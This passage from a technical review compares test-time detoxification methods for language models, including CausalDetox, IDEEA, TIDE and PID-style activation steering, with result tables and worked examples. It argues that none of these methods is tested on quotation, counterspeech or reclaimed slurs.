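Adding v once moves the input to (1.75, 0.25). Adding the global average would move it to (2.5, −0.5), which leaves most of the coarseness and overcorrects the contempt.

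The advantage was much smaller in practice. These are the results for Llama-3-8B on sentences derived from ToxiGen, with toxicity scored by Detoxify:

| Correction | Toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| Global direction, heads chosen by probe accuracy | 0.208 | 19.4 |
| Global direction, heads chosen by CausalDetox | 0.183 | 13.0 |
| Local direction, 64 similar examples | 0.236 | 15.9 |
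| Local direction, 128 similar examples | 0.222 | 14.8 |
| Local direction, 256 similar examples | 0.173 | 14.8 |

The local direction beat the global one only with 256 examples, by just 0.01 and with higher perplexity. Using fewer examples makes the direction more specific to the input, but it did clearly worse, probably because averages over so few examples are too noisy. Choosing better heads helped more than choosing a direction for each input. Wang, Chen and colleagues also warn that searching the stored examples delays every response.

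The method adapts to each input based on its resemblance to the stored examples, but those are single sentences with no surrounding conversation. If someone quotes a slur to object to it, the closest examples may well be hostile sentences about the same group, and the method would then correct the quotation as if it were an attack. The main experiments don't test quotation, counterspeech or reclaimed terms.

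### A choice between clusters

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) prepares a few directions in advance instead of computing a new one for each input. For each chosen attention head, it sorts the vectors of safe responses into two to six clusters and does the same for unsafe responses. It then pairs each unsafe cluster with a safe one so that the pairs' directions are as close to parallel as possible. As the model writes, IDEEA finds the cluster nearest to the head's current vector and adds the direction for that cluster's pair. Another version picks the direction best aligned with the current vector.

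They tested toxicity by giving Llama-3-8B malicious prompts from a collection they had not used to find the directions. Another language model judged whether the responses were safe:

| Correction | Safe responses |
| --- | --- |
| None | 74.0% |
| One fixed direction per head | 79.1% |
| IDEEA, best-aligned direction | 78.9% |
| IDEEA, nearest cluster | 84.7% |
| One fixed sparse-autoencoder feature | 91.7% |

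A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that breaks a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Adding one of these features to every input worked better than choosing between clusters. IDEEA beat the ordinary fixed direction, but only with one of its two ways of choosing.

A response can also be safe because it is evasive or meaningless. Wang, Li and colleagues account for this when testing truthfulness by also measuring whether answers are informative. In Llama-2-7B, a fixed direction raised the share of truthful answers from 93.7% to 95.7% but lowered the share of informative ones from 63.0% to 54.9%. When they counted only answers that were both truthful and informative, IDEEA's better version improved on the unaltered models by 34% on average, compared with 16% for the fixed direction. For toxicity they report only the share of safe responses,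 which does not measure how useful or fluent the responses were.

IDEEA can use a different direction at every token, but it chooses it using only the current vector, so earlier conversation affects the choice only if it has moved that vector closer to another cluster. Comparing a vector with at most 12 cluster centres should take little computation. The main experiments do not test whether any cluster separates quotations or counterspeech from attacks.

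### Searching for a lower score

Saglam and Kalogerias propose a method that needs no toxic and nontoxic examples. TIDE (test-time iterative detoxification via embeddings) changes the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before they enter the model's first layer:

1. Let the model continue the prompt, and score the continuation with a toxicity classifier. Stop if the score is below 0.5.
2. Make eight or 16 copies of the prompt's vectors with small random changes, let the model continue each copy, and score the results.
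3. Use the scores to estimate which way toxicity rises most steeply, and move the original vectors the opposite way.
4. Repeat, up to ten times.

If X stands for the prompt's vectors, s for the score, Uᵢ for a random change and μ for its size, the estimated gradient is

g = (1/N) Σ [(s(X + μUᵢ) − s(X))/μ] Uᵢ

Suppose the original score is 0.8 and μ = 0.1. A change along (1, 0) raises the score to 0.9, and a change along (0, 1) lowers it to 0.6. Then g is the average of 1 × (1, 0) and −2 × (0, 1), which is (0.5, −1). TIDE moves the prompt the other way, along (−0.5, 1). The changes are so small that converting the vectors back into tokens still gives the original prompt.

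On the challenge prompts, TIDE cut GPT-2 Large's average highest toxicity score from 0.591 to 0.156 and raised perplexity from 4.13 to 5.53. DeStein, which steers along directions computed beforehand, scored lower, at 0.116, but its perplexity was 8.72. On Llama-3.1-8B, TIDE barely differed from RAD, scoring 0.184 against 0.194 at almost the same perplexity. TIDE averaged nine seconds per prompt and RAD averaged one, though half the prompts took TIDE no more than 3.25 seconds.

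Perspective both guided TIDE and scored its output, which gave TIDE an advantage. When Detoxify scored the same continuations, TIDE still had lower toxicity scores than RAD on all four models tested, but the difference on Llama was small (0.123 against 0.127).

Saglam and Kalogerias write that, for methods that change the input vectors, detoxification "appears largely resolved". This is too strong, because TIDE minimises a classifier's score, and Perspective cannot distinguish an accurate quotation from an attack. TIDE runs a new search for every prompt, so it adapts closely to the input. But if a prompt asks the model to finish a witness's account of a threat, the search will steer the model away from the right words. TIDE can use any scoring function, including one that reads the whole conversation, but the researchers did not test it that way.

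### Eightfold reductions with fixed vectors

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, achieve large reductions without choosing a direction for each input. At each layer k, they start from r(k), the average nontoxic vector minus the average toxic one. Adding r(k) brings the two averages closer together, but some difference usually remains in later layers. To correct it, they borrow a formula that engineers use to keep machines at a set speed or temperature:

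u(k) = K_P r(k) + K_I [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + K_D [r(k) − r(k − 1)]

The first term responds to the current difference, the second to differences that have persisted through earlier layers, and the third to how quickly the difference is changing, which helps prevent overcorrection. Suppose the differences in three successive layers are single numbers, 4, 3 and 2, and the three constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The correction in the third layer is then 2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 2.65, whereas the first term alone would give 2.

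The feedback operates between layers while the researchers compute the vectors from example texts. The model then adds the same vectors to every input, so the feedback doesn't respond to a user's conversation.

They tested two models on 1,000 random prompts from Real Toxicity Prompts. The middle column is for a simpler fixed-vector method, Mean-AcT, that also works through the layers in order:

| Model and grader | No steering | Mean-AcT | Feedback |
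| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, classifier | 4.17% | 0.68% | 0.51% |
| Gemma-2-2B, language model | 13.42% | 3.23% | 2.90% |
| Llama-3-8B, classifier | 5.80% | 1.21% | 0.72% |
| Llama-3-8B, language model | 15.00% | 5.09% | 4.36% |

Toxicity as measured by the classifier fell about eightfold. As measured by the language model, it fell 4.6-fold and 3.4-fold according to Nguyen and colleagues' table, although their text says about eightfold for this measure too. Mean-AcT had already achieved most of the reduction. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 9% in Gemma and 6% in Llama, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points respectively. Adding a precomputed vector at each layer takes hardly any extra computation.

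This eightfold reduction isn't directly comparable with SASA's halving, because SASA was tested on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text and scored on the worst of 25 continuations. But it is evidence that a method can work well without choosing a direction for each input. Comparisons within single experiments also support this, since CausalDetox's local directions barely beat its global one, and IDEEA did worse than a fixed feature.

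The evidence is better for varying when a method intervenes. *GAPS* (2026) compares constant steering with two methods, CAST and DSAS, that turn steering on or off at each token. In the two models tested, both methods had lower perplexity than constant steering at the same level of toxicity. The paper's own method, which sets a separate gate for each dimension of the steering vector, also preserved more general knowledge in Gemma-3-4B, though it made little difference in Qwen3-1.7B. Singh, Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit when they weakened their gradient-based subspace only before tokens that a classifier predicted would be toxic.

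### Sparing quotation

None of the main experiments in these studies tests whether a method preserves quotation, counterspeech or reclaimed slurs. The usual tests can't measure this because they count any toxic-looking continuation as a failure, whatever its purpose, so a method could score very well by preventing a model from quoting profanity.

A suitable test would use pairs of prompts that call for the same offensive words. In one, the model must complete a witness's quotation of a threat in a court transcript. In the other, it has the same transcript, but the user asks it to send the threat to a neighbour. Suppose an unaltered model produces the words 90% of the time in both cases. A correction that lowers both figures to 30% has reduced toxicity scores but made the model worse at quoting testimony. One that lowers the first figure only to 85% and the second to 30% has responded to how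 the words are used. For reclaimed slurs, the prompts could differ in who is speaking and to whom.

Some of the methods could probably do better on such a test with different inputs. Self-debiasing uses a written description as its standard, and that description could specify text that "threatens the reader" instead of text that "contains a threat". Current models might well follow that distinction, since even GPT-4 flagged less counterspeech after Gligorić and colleagues added an explanation of use and mention to the prompt. CausalDetox could store quotations and friendly uses of slurs with a difference of (0, 0), so inputs close to them would receive little local correction. It would also have to stop shrinking towards the global average in those cases, or it would still push every quotation partway towards politeness.
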